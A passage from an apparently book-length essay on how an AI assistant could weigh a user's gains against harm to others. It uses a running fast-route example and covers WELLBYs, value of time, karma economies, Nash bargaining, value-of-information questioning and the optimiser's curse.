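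That example requires people to compare answers very different from those the model tends to produce. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, the distortion stays within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. They conclude in their plain-language summary that disagreement among users does not usually make RLHF break down. This removes the most alarming of the 2025 results, but the limit of 2.34 still applies to every method that gets one comparison per user.

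An average over all users can also hide a group that does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the same guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, by letting the system give different answers to different users. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They also point out that, oddly, the limit given by the formula approaches 1 when β is small and keeps growing as β rises. This is because all the information about how strongly people prefer an answer comes from their mistakes, and people who always choose the answer they prefer make none.

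These results assume that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. Gölz and colleagues put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and give all users the same β, as do Brodkey and colleagues. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) also starts from preferences normalised to a common size. Using the same β for everyone is a statistical version of counting just-noticeable differences. If two users each pick the option they value more 73% of the time, the difference in value is treated as equally large for both. If users differ in how steadily they choose, the steadier ones will count for more, and a distortion of 1.08 will not reflect this.

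An assistant that took *B* from a reward model would therefore measure benefit in units of consistency and harm in dollars. The designer could convert each user's benefit into dollars by adding prices to some of the comparisons, but the same gain would still look larger for a rich user than for a poor one.

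## Other units, and rules that need no common unit

Measuring gains in dollars favours richer users, because each dollar matters less to them. A designer could instead choose a unit that rich and poor hold in more equal amounts, such as life satisfaction, time or a fixed allowance of tokens. She could also look for a rule that doesn't convert one person's gain into the units of another's loss.

### Years of life satisfaction

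British officials can measure the effects of a policy in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Researchers estimate how much something affects life satisfaction by comparing the ratings of people who have and haven't experienced it, rather than by asking people how much it affected them. By one estimate, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points.

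HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, published in 2021, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the 0.46 WELLBYs a person loses in a year of unemployment are worth £5,980, on top of the lost pay.

The bottom of the range comes from the official value of a year in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. Healthy people rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life no better than death would rate 1, so a healthy year is worth seven points and one point is worth £10,023. The top comes from Daniel Fujiwara's finding that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the logarithm of income. At an income of *M*, an extra pound then adds 1.96/*M* points, so a person would pay *M*/1.96 pounds per point. With average earnings of £30,673, that is £15,649. The £13,000 is the midpoint of the two figures after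 rounding.

The rating of 1 for a life no better than death is partly guesswork. One small survey put it at about 2, which would raise the lower figure to £11,693. The Treasury chose 1 because many more people rate their lives at 2 or below than take their own lives.

Officials adjust the value for inflation and for growth in income per head. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The method hasn't changed. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Chancellor planned to update the guidance, she cited the 2021 text and announced no revision.

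A WELLBY has the same money value whatever a person earns, which HM Treasury justifies on grounds of equity. But HM Treasury also acknowledges that wellbeing studies typically assume that the steps along the scale are equal, as the estimates of η from happiness surveys did, and that a point means the same for everybody. Someone who uses the whole scale will therefore count for more than someone who always answers between 6 and 8, unless the designer normalises their ratings, which requires further assumptions.

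WELLBY values can also differ a good deal from willingness to pay. In a study for the water company Anglian Water, sewage flooding inside a home cost £145,220 per property when valued in WELLBYs and £101,500 when customers stated what they would pay to avoid it. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. An assistant that measured its user's benefit by one method and the harm to others by the other would bias the comparison.

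The unit is also too coarse for most of what an assistant does. At £15,920 a year, one point of life satisfaction is worth about £44 a day. If the fast route cost other people £3, it would have to raise the user's life satisfaction by 0.07 points for a whole day to offset that cost. No survey could detect that in one person, and HM Treasury warns that valuing one-off events this way is unlikely to produce realistic figures. WELLBYs are better suited to lasting changes, such as moving to a noisier street.

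### Minutes of free time

Everyone gets 24 hours a day, so a designer might count benefits and harms in minutes. In the theory of time described earlier, dividing by λ, the utility of one more dollar, converted utility into dollars. Dividing instead by μ, the utility of one more hour in the day, converts it into hours of free time. The value of saving an hour of travel becomes

κ/μ = 1 − *U*_T/μ,

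which is more than 1 for anyone who dislikes travelling, since *U*_T is then negative.

The traveller in the earlier example valued an extra hour in her day at $16 and an hour less in traffic at $20. Avoiding 12 minutes of traffic is worth 12 × 20/16 = 15 minutes of free time to her. If her income rose and both dollar values doubled, the answer would still be 15 minutes, so being richer would not in itself give her a larger claim.

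Delay to other drivers is already measured in minutes, though it may need a similar adjustment for unpleasantness. For noise, the assistant needs to know how much free time a neighbour would give up to avoid the extra car. The user should get the fast route if she would give up 5 minutes and the slow one if she would give up 20.

Using minutes assumes that a free hour is worth the same to everyone, just as using dollars assumes that a dollar is. A retired person with empty afternoons might give up half an hour for a quieter street, while a carer with two jobs might not give up five minutes, even if the noise bothers her more. Money also buys free time, so people who can pay for a cleaner and a taxi have more of it to offer, and the rich regain some of their advantage. Governments set one money value of time for everyone. When only delays are at stake, this has much the same effect as counting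 in minutes, and it has the same weakness.

### Equal budgets of karma

In a karma economy, people spend tokens that they can't trade for money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a motorway with priority lanes. Each day, drivers bid tokens for access. The highest bidders get in and give up tokens, which all drivers share at the end of the day. A driver who stays in the slow lanes today therefore has more tokens to spend on a day when she is late.

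A two-day version shows why people would save their tokens. Suppose the priority lanes have room for half the drivers, everyone has one token, and each driver's urgency is high or low with equal probability each day. A driver whose urgency is low today could use her token now and gain *u*_low. If she waits, the worst case is that everyone else has waited too. She then has an even chance of getting in tomorrow, when her urgency will on average be halfway between low and high, so she expects to gain (*u*_low + *u*_high)/4. Waiting is better whenever *u*_high is more than three times *u*_low, whatever other drivers do.

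Like the monthly allowance of points described earlier, karma discourages drivers from claiming that every trip is urgent. But with karma, bidding determines how much each driver spends on a trip, and the karma spent goes back to the users.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, in 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, players were paired at random and each was given a private urgency. Whoever bid more karma won a prize worth their own urgency. In half of the groups, urgency was 5 or 1 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Players earned money according to their total score.

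Karma changed the groups' total scores by between −0.87% and 17.26% compared with awarding each prize at random, and only one group did worse. The researchers also ranked players by how much they gained and compared them with equally ranked players under random allocation. The top 90% did better with karma. The bottom 10% did worse, but these were mostly people who had stopped playing and whose bids the software set to zero.

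Always giving the prize to the more urgent player would have raised total scores by about 33% in the first set of groups and 50% in the second. The average gains work out to roughly 5% and 10%, less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Players' main mistake was bidding too much when their urgency was low. Those who bid within about one token of the theoretical optimum got nearly the full benefit, which suggests that software bidding on a user's behalf could do much better than the average player.

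Karma-like systems are also used outside the laboratory, as when American food banks bid for donated food with tokens called shares. According to Elokda and colleagues, this system significantly increased food bank participation and made donations move more smoothly. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) uses numerical studies to explore how a designer can pursue different goals by changing what winners pay and how the system redistributes the payments.

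Karma equalises people's opportunities over time, by design without comparing the size of their needs. If one user's urgency is always ten times another's but rises and falls in the same pattern, Elokda and colleagues want the system to treat the two alike, because otherwise everyone would exaggerate. This is reasonable for commuters who are all late now and then, but harsher on someone with a constant serious need, such as a patient who must reach a dialysis clinic on time three days a week. She gets the same budget as a driver who is mildly impatient three days a week. The designer could give her more tokens, but would then have to judge her needs against other people's.

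An assistant could use karma to decide which users get to drive down a residential street this morning, but somebody would still have to decide how many cars the residents should put up with. Giving residents tokens to bid for quiet would bring them into the system, but karma works best for needs that come and go, and a light sleeper needs quiet every night.

### The least harmful of the near-ties

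A simpler rule avoids comparing benefits and harms between people for as long as possible. The assistant picks the option that does least harm to others from among those its user would rate about equal to the best one. If the user doesn't care which of two hotels she gets, the assistant can choose the less harmful one without knowing what a dollar, a minute or a point of life satisfaction is worth to anyone.

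Google Maps uses a version of this rule. In March 2021, Google announced that the app would by default suggest the route with the lowest carbon footprint if it took about as long as the fastest one. When the greener route was much slower, the app would show both and let the driver choose. The feature launched in the United States later that year. In its 2024 environmental report, Google estimated that the feature had prevented more than 2.9 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by the end of 2023.

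Google calculated this figure by subtracting its estimate of the fuel drivers used on the greener routes from its estimate of what they would have used on the fastest ones, so the result depends on the company's own models. It is still good evidence that a near-tie rule can make a large total difference through choices that most drivers barely notice. Drivers also get some of the benefit because they buy less fuel, so they give up less than they would under a rule that protected only strangers.

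The rule still contains an exchange rate, because someone must decide what "about equal" means. Suppose a greener route takes one minute longer and saves a tenth of a litre of petrol, or about 0.23 kg of carbon dioxide. If fuel costs $1 a litre and the harm from carbon dioxide is $200 a tonne, the driver saves 10 cents and other people gain nearly 5 cents. At the official $19.40 an hour, her minute is worth 32 cents. An assistant that suggests the greener route therefore accepts a net loss to her of 22 cents for a gain to others of nearly 5 cents. An assistant maximising *B* − *S* would suggest the faster route unless her time was worth less than about $8.80 an hour.

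The exchange rate also jumps at the edge of the tolerance. With a tolerance of two minutes, the assistant would give up two minutes of the user's time to spare others one cent of harm, as if her time were worth at most 30 cents an hour. But it would not give up three minutes to spare them $50, as if her time were worth at least $1,000 an hour. In the running example, 12 minutes is outside the tolerance, so the user gets the fast route whether it costs other people $3 or $300.

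An option that nobody takes can also change the result. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and does $4 of harm to others, and another takes 32 minutes and does $1. With a two-minute tolerance, the assistant picks the second. If a new road then adds a 29-minute route that does $6 of harm, the 32-minute route is no longer within two minutes of the fastest, so the assistant picks the 30-minute one and harm to others rises from $1 to $4.

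Small losses also add up. If an assistant gives up two minutes of a user's time ten times a day, she loses 20 minutes, which she would notice. A designer could limit the daily total, or apply the rule only to differences smaller than the error in the assistant's own estimates. Used that way, the rule prevents some harm and takes almost nothing from the user, but it leaves every larger conflict unresolved.

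### Multiplying gains over a fallback

In 1950, John Nash proposed a rule for two people who have to agree on something and will end up with a known fallback if they don't. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be their utilities from an option, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their utilities from the fallback. Nash's rule considers only options that leave neither person worse off than the fallback, and picks the one with the largest

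(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an option if another would be better for both people. It treats them alike when their situations are symmetrical. Removing options it didn't pick doesn't change its choice, and neither does rescaling one person's utilities.

The user in the previous chapter scores the slow route 8 and the fast route 10, while the neighbour scores them 10 and 7. Suppose the fallback is the worst outcome for each, no trip for the user and a night of roadworks for the neighbour, both scored 0. The slow route's product is 8 × 10 = 80 and the fast route's is 10 × 7 = 70, so the assistant picks the slow route. Multiplying all the user's scores by ten changes the products to 800 and 700 but not the choice, whereas it would change the choice if the assistant added the scores instead.

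The rule compares percentage changes. Moving from the slow route to the fast one raises the user's gain over the fallback by 25%, from 8 to 10, and cuts the neighbour's by 30%, from 10 to 7. Since 1.25 × 0.7 is less than 1, the product falls. Percentages have no units, so the scales used to measure each person's gain don't affect the result, but percentages depend heavily on the starting point.

| Fallback | User's score | Neighbour's score | Slow route | Fast route | Choice |
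|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trip; roadworks | 0 | 0 | 80 | 70 | slow |
| A bus; roadworks | 7 | 0 | 10 | 21 | fast |
| No trip; a noisy evening | 0 | 6 | 32 | 10 | slow |
| The slow route | 8 | 10 | 0 | ruled out | slow |
| The fast route | 10 | 7 | ruled out | 0 | fast |

Each person's feelings about the two routes are the same in every row. In the second row, the user wins because she could have taken a bus she likes nearly as much as the slow route. Nash's rule favors people who have good alternatives. This makes sense as a prediction of how two people would bargain, since the one who can walk away has the stronger position. But it is a doubtful standard of fairness, because richer people usually have better alternatives. In the last two rows, one of the routes is itself the fallback, and the rule keeps it. A designer who uses the rule therefore has to decide whether the residents are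 entitled to a quiet street or the user is entitled to drive down it, which is the question an exchange rate was supposed to settle.

With more people, the rule multiplies everyone's gains over the fallback. If 100 residents each lose 1% of their gain, the product falls by about 63%, so the user's gain would have to be about 2.7 times as large to make up for it. The rule excludes any option that leaves even one resident below her fallback.

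Elokda and colleagues defend maximising the product of people's gains, which they call Nash welfare, as a way of combining fairness with efficiency when nobody can compare people's needs. They concede that it often gives trivial results for one-off decisions. Suppose two drivers want the last place in a priority lane, and getting it is worth *a* to one and *b* to the other. If the first gets it with probability *p*, the product is *ap* × *b*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = ½ whatever *a* and *b* are. Each driver therefore has an even chance of getting the place, even if one is in labour and the other is going shopping.

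Over many days, however, the rule can compare the urgency of each trip with that of the same driver's other trips, and give each driver priority on the days she needs it most. The paper shows that a karma economy does this in many settings when everyone bids optimally. The paper's general formula also lets the designer raise each person's gain to a power, for instance to give emergency carers more priority. Interpersonal weights can therefore return as exponents, and setting every exponent to 1 is also a choice.

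### The rules that AI developers publish

Two leading developers publish documents describing how their assistants should behave, and neither uses a common unit. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to weigh costs and benefits by judgement. The constitution lists factors that affect how much a possible harm should count, including its likelihood, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. It also lists values that may conflict, such as privacy, personal autonomy and access to information, without ranking them. A few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of the benefits.

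The constitution has no formula for combining these considerations, but some of its advice is roughly quantitative. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Refusing on that basis implies that the harm from one misuse would outweigh the benefit to nearly a million honest users. This is a break-even calculation like those described in the first chapter, although the constitution doesn't state the benefit or the harm in any unit.

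OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. In the December 2025 version, the assistant follows developer and user instructions unless they conflict with higher-level rules, which include restrictions on specific kinds of harm. The Model Spec acknowledges that helping a user can conflict with protecting other people, and mostly handles this by listing the kinds of request that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer. For assistants that act on a user's behalf, it adds guidance on limiting side effects and telling the user about them.

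The drive through the residential street is legal and falls in none of the forbidden categories. Under the Model Spec, an assistant would probably take the fast route if its user asked for the quickest way home. Under Anthropic's constitution, the assistant would give some weight to the noise and delay, but the document doesn't specify how many minutes of the user's time they outweigh. Using judgement lets the assistant consider details that a formula leaves out, but it also makes the assistant harder to check, because a critic can't tell from either document whether $3 or $30 of harm should have changed the route.

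### Goods with no common measure

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a common unit for certain goods. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways. They use commodities, but they respect persons and may revere a sacred place. Suppose the short cut runs past a cemetery during a burial. On her view, entering the burial in *S* at $3 would be wrong even if nobody could suggest a better number, because pricing the mourners' ceremony treats it as something to use or trade.

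Joseph Raz gives a more formal account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Suppose a user thinks about the burial and finds that neither saving 12 minutes nor leaving the mourners in peace seems better. If the two were equally good, saving 13 minutes would be better than leaving the mourners in peace. But she may find that the extra minute doesn't settle the choice, which suggests that the two weren't equal.

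Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they are still comparable, and calls them "on a par". This matters to a designer because an assistant can't reason about options that it can't compare at all, but options on a par can each have strong points worth showing to the user. Sceptics reply that one option may be better even if the user can't tell, or that "better" has vague boundaries, as "bald" does. The test with the extra minute doesn't rule out either explanation.

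If some options are on a par, a more capable assistant won't find that one of them is better. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, reaches this conclusion even for an AI system that draws correct inferences from all the available data. Such a system can still help a person commit to one of the options and so give herself a new reason to choose it. This kind of help suits a choice between two careers better than a choice between a user's interests and those of a group of mourners, because the user's commitment to getting home early gives the mourners no reason to accept the noise.

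Economists usually reply with the argument from the first chapter that every choice implies a trade-off. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour and her assistant drives past the burial to save 12 minutes, it has treated the disturbance as costing less than $4. HM Treasury has officials reason similarly about benefits they can't price. They may work out how much such a benefit would have to be worth for a proposal to break even, then explain whether it is likely to be worth that much.

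This reply does show that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off, and that ignoring it can have serious consequences. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year, for the same money, by shifting spending from less cost-effective life-saving programmes to more cost-effective ones. Officials who refused on principle to compare lives with dollars would not have seen this.

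But a single choice gives only a bound on how much someone values something. A user who refuses an offer of $100 to miss a friend's wedding has shown that $100 isn't enough, but not that a larger sum would be, or that she would have paid $100 to attend. Inferring a trade-off from an assistant's behavior also doesn't show that the trade-off was right. If an assistant drives past every burial, we can infer that it gives little weight to disturbing mourners, but not how much the disturbance matters to them.

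Choices that fit no single price aren't always irrational either. Suppose a user regards a seaside hotel and a mountain hotel as on a par, and adding a $20 voucher to one doesn't make her prefer it. She might swap the seaside hotel with a voucher for the mountain hotel, then swap the mountain hotel for the seaside one without a voucher, and end up $20 worse off. Economists often use such sequences to argue that a rational person must have a complete ranking. An assistant that keeps a record of past swaps can decline the second one without putting a dollar value on being by the sea.

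## Deciding when the user's value is uncertain

An assistant may easily misestimate *B* by a factor of two, but it still has to pick a route. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected net benefit. For each route, the assistant calculates *B* − *S* at each possible value of *B*, then averages the results, weighted by probability.

### What an answer is worth

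Suppose the user's hour is equally likely to be worth $8 or $30, so the 12 minutes are worth either $1.60 or $6. The fast route still costs other people $3.

| Policy | If her hour is worth $8 | If her hour is worth $30 | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the slow route | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always take the fast route | −$1.40 | $3.00 | $0.80 |
| Find out first, then choose | $0 | $3.00 | $1.50 |

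The 12 minutes are worth $3.80 on average, so without more information the assistant should take the fast route and expect a net gain of $0.80. If it first learned the value of the user's time, it would take the fast route only when her hour was worth $30, and the expected gain would be $1.50. A question about her time is therefore worth at most the difference, $0.70, on this trip. An hour of her time is worth $19 on average, so a minute of her attention costs about $0.32, and a one-minute question is worth asking.

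The answer would be worth less if the assistant were already fairly sure. With a 90% chance that her hour is worth $30, a perfect answer would be worth only 14 cents. A one-minute question is worth asking when that chance is between about 5% and 72%.

The user's answer can also be wrong. If it identifies her true value only 80% of the time, the question is worth 26 cents and no longer justifies a minute of her attention. Below about 68% accuracy, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant should take the fast route whatever she answers.

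In this example, the question leaves the user worse off and benefits other people. Her answer changes the route only if her hour is worth $8, in which case she loses a saving of $1.60 and others avoid a cost of $3. If the chance that her hour is worth $30 were only 25%, the assistant would start from the slow route, and a question could get her the fast one. She therefore has a selfish reason to welcome questions only from an assistant that would otherwise choose the slow route.

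Several systems now make this calculation with a language model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model estimate how much each possible question would improve its final decision, subtract a fixed penalty per question, and stop asking when no question's expected benefit exceeded the penalty. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flights, where it had to infer a traveller's tastes from five earlier choices. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in one test with five penalty levels, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored zero. The researchers also assumed the size of the penalty and didn't measure how much questions bother people.

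*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the possibility that the user corrects the assistant after it acts. In simulated cooking tasks, the paper's system satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where simulated users could correct wrong answers, the system asked less and relied on the corrections. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a designer can't assume that more reasoning will make a model ask when it should. Neither team tested its method on real users.

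User corrections are less useful when the assistant's mistake harms somebody else, since a user who wasn't in a hurry has no reason to complain about getting the fast route. An assistant that learned only from complaints would increasingly choose the fast route for everyone.

### One answer for many trips

If the user makes the same drive every working day and her value of time is stable, one answer serves every trip. At $0.70 a trip, a perfect answer is worth $175 over 250 working days. A ten-minute interview costs about $3.17 of her time, and the benefit exceeds that by the fifth trip. The answer that was right only 80% of the time, which wasn't worth a minute of her time for one drive, is worth it by the second day if she drives daily.

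The calculation changes if an hour of her time is worth $8 on some mornings and $30 on others. The assistant learns nothing new from hearing that the average is $19. It should ask what makes a morning urgent, and she might reply that she needs the fast route whenever she has a meeting before ten. If her calendar then lets the assistant classify four mornings in five correctly, the rule is worth 26 cents a trip, or $65 a year, and she doesn't have to answer the question every day.

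### The optimiser's curse

Real searches usually involve more than two options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so picking the top one favors overestimated options as well as good ones.

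Suppose three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $1. On average, the best-looking option will seem 85 cents better than it is. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overestimate is about twice the standard deviation. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that it shrinks more slowly than they first thought. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 in the original paper.

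For an assistant that maximises *B* − *S*, this error is biased against other people. Suppose a user's regular hotel disturbs nobody, while each of ten hotels on a quiet residential street is worth $2 more to her but does $3 worth of harm to the neighbours. The assistant should therefore always book the regular hotel. Suppose also that its estimates of the extra benefit have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $2. If it considers one of the ten hotels, it will wrongly estimate the extra benefit at more than $3 about 31% of the time. If it considers all ten, at least one will look worth the harm 97.5% of the time. Searching more widely therefore makes the assistant more likely to choose a harmful hotel, even though its individual estimates are no less accurate.

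The curse arises only when errors differ between options. If the assistant overestimates what the user's time is worth, it overvalues every fast route by the same percentage, and comparing more routes won't reveal or remove the mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for options of that kind. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected benefit is

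*m* + *b*(*B̂* − *m*), where *b* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

Here *B̂* is the raw estimate, *m* is the average benefit of options of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true benefits, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error. A precise estimate has a *b* near 1 and barely changes, but *b* falls as the error grows, so a noisy estimate moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts by trial and error, uses it to correct the apparent gains of winning prompts.

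Suppose the assistant expects hotels on the street to be worth $2 more to the user on average, with a standard deviation of $1. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of $2, so *b* is 0.2. A raw estimate of $6 becomes $2.80, which no longer justifies $3 of harm. The raw estimate would have to be above $7 to justify it. If all ten hotels are worth exactly $2, the chance that at least one has a raw estimate that high is about 6%.

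In many decisions, shrinking every estimate by the same proportion lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. Here it can change the ranking, because the assistant shrinks *B* but not *S*. Suppose one hotel has an estimated benefit of $10 and does $6 of harm, while another has an estimated benefit of $4 and does $1 of harm. Using the raw estimates, the first hotel ranks higher, with a net benefit of $4 compared with $3. If the average benefit is $2 and *b* is 0.5, the estimated benefits become $6 and $3, and the second hotel ranks higher, with a net benefit of $2 compared with $0.

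Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found in *Valuing Winners* that uncorrected estimates do well when the only goal is to pick the best option in an experiment. Correcting them matters more when someone also needs to know whether the winner's gain justifies its cost, as an assistant does when it weighs the fast route against harm to others. Berman et al. also found that no correction was best in every setting, and that some make estimates so variable that it is hard to tell whether the winner beats an existing default.

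Shrinkage is only as good as the assistant's estimate of its own errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model looks accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the option chosen with it has no real benefit, because the optimiser found a region with little data where the model was badly wrong. An assistant that searches hundreds of hotel listings could make the same mistake by finding the ones whose descriptions most inflate a language model's estimate.

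Shrinkage also treats unusual people as more typical than they are. A user who loves old buildings may really value a hotel on the quiet street at $6 more, but the assistant will count that as $2.80. If it asked her and her answer reduced the standard deviation of the error to $0.50, *b* would rise to 0.8 and the assistant would count the $6 as $5.20.

The curse can also affect the choice of questions. Dong and colleagues' system asks the question with the highest estimated value, so it will tend to overestimate that question's value. This may partly explain why it asked too many questions when the penalty for each one was high.

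### Recommenders that hold back

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study an app that suggests places to go after work, such as restaurants, gyms and museums. Such apps often rank places by popularity and ratings, and may send someone across town to a restaurant she enjoys less than the traffic annoys her. Uğurel and Yabe define the net utility of an outing as

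*U* = *V* − *C* + ε,

where *V* is the user's enjoyment, *C* is the cost of getting there and ε covers everything the model leaves out. *C* includes her travel time, multiplied by her value of time, and her spending on fuel and parking. They propose two rules for when the app should hold back:

- **Positive utility probability.** The app suggests a place only if the probability that *U* is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
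- **Regret minimisation.** The app suggests a place only if its expected regret is below a set tolerance. Regret is the difference in net utility between the best place available and the suggested one.

If any places pass, the app suggests the one its usual ranking puts highest. If none do, it makes no suggestion and the user chooses. Raising the threshold blocks more bad suggestions but also more good ones. In the simulation, a threshold of 90% blocked every suggestion.

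Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city. The app learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on the 60th. They averaged five runs and compared the rules with no app, an ordinary app, and a hypothetical app that knew each traveller's preferences perfectly.

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | Users worse off than with their own choice |
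|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 0.052 | 41.5% | n/a |
| Ordinary app | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule, 30% threshold | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Probability rule, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary app left 39.7% of users worse off and 43.8% better off. Both rules did much better, but the regret rule withheld 45% of possible suggestions and the stricter probability rule withheld 62%. The difference between the two rules was small compared with the variation between runs.

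The paper slightly overstates these gains. It says the rules close about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary app and perfect knowledge and cut the share of harmed users by roughly 30%, but the figures in the table imply about half and about 21%.

The ranking of the policies held in 34 of 35 checks that each changed one setting. In the exception, the researchers doubled the app's uncertainty about its users, and the regret rule did worse than the ordinary app while the probability rule's results barely changed. The simulation is also a favourable test, because the app judges outings with much the same formula that determines how the simulated travellers feel about them, and real people may not fit that formula.

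*C* covers only the user's own costs, so neither rule counts the traffic delay that one user's trip causes others in the simulated city. A designer could add *S* to *C*, though the two rules would then treat the running example differently. The fast route has a 50% chance of being worth its $3 cost, so the probability rule rejects it at a threshold of 60% and allows it at 30%. That rule does not account for the possible gain of $3 being larger than the possible loss of $1.40.

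The regret rule does take the amounts into account. The fast route has an expected regret of $0.70, because half the time the slow route would have been better by $1.40. The slow route has an expected regret of $1.50. The route with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected net benefit, and its expected regret equals the value of a perfect answer from the user. An assistant could therefore set its tolerance for regret at the cost of a question, and ask the user instead of withdrawing when the expected regret is higher.

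### When the assistant can't ask

Often the assistant has to act when the user is busy or tired of answering questions. It could then assume she is like the average person, infer her value from her past choices, or show her the trade-off and let her decide.

A population average is easy to get. At the official American rate of $19.40 an hour, the fast route is better. A designer who knows the user's income could start from half of her hourly income. A language model's guess is a poor substitute because models' guesses vary widely.

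The average can be the right default even when it gives most users the wrong route. Suppose 80% of users value an hour at $8 and 20% at $60. The average is $18.40, so the assistant gives everyone the fast route, though it is the wrong choice for the 80%. This still produces an average net gain of $0.68 a trip, because the hurried minority gain so much. Using the median of $8 would send everyone the slow way and lose that gain. But the neighbours are harmed by every mistaken fast trip, which is a reason to replace the average with a better estimate as soon as possible.

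The user's past choices can gradually replace the population average. If she once paid $2 to save 10 minutes, an hour was worth at least $12 to her that day, and if she turned down a $5 toll for the same saving, it was worth less than $30. The assistant can combine such evidence with the average by shrinkage. Suppose values across the population average $19 an hour with a standard deviation of $10, and each past choice gives an estimate with a standard error of $20. If her choices imply $9 an hour, the combined estimate is $17 after one choice and about $14.70 after three, which is low enough for the assistant to switch her to the slow route.

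Some records are poor evidence of how much a user values her time. If the assistant chose the fast route last month and the user didn't object, she may not have noticed. Uğurel and Yabe's app raises its estimate of a user's value of time by 5% when she dislikes a distant outing that should have suited her, but lowers it by only 3% when she enjoys a longer trip. An even mix of the two therefore raises the estimate. This discourages distant suggestions in their app, but in an assistant that maximises *B* − *S*, it would give the user's minutes more weight and lead the assistant to accept more harm to others.

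The assistant could also show the user the trade-off, for example "12 minutes faster, about $3 of delay and noise for other people", and let her choose. This respects her judgement and takes only a few seconds. But other people bear the delay and noise, so showing the trade-off works only if she cares about them.

Field evidence suggests that such displays have a small effect. Paul Lohmann and colleagues reported in 2022 that carbon labels in university canteens reduced the share of high-carbon meals by about 3 percentage points and emissions per meal by about 4%, based on more than 80,000 meal choices. Drivers may respond differently because, unlike diners, they could be late if they choose the lower-carbon option.

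An effect of that size would barely justify the display in the running example. If the display persuaded 5% of the users whose time is worth $8 an hour to take the slow route, the average gain would be 3.5 cents a trip, while five seconds of reading costs 2.6 cents. If it also persuaded 5% of the users whose time is worth $30 an hour, the loss of 7.5 cents would outweigh the gain. That could happen because the users who respond are the considerate ones, who may be in as much of a hurry as anyone else.

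The assistant's wording may also matter. *Save A Tree or 6 kg of CO2?* (2024) describes experiments in which people choose between two rides and see carbon figures for both, one or neither. The researchers expected the figures to influence choices only when both rides had one, because people have no sense of whether 6 kg is a lot. They also tested adding a reference point, such as average weekly emissions in the person's community. For the same reason, an assistant should probably show the harm from both routes, and it might express delay as "about 9 minutes of other drivers' time" instead of $3.

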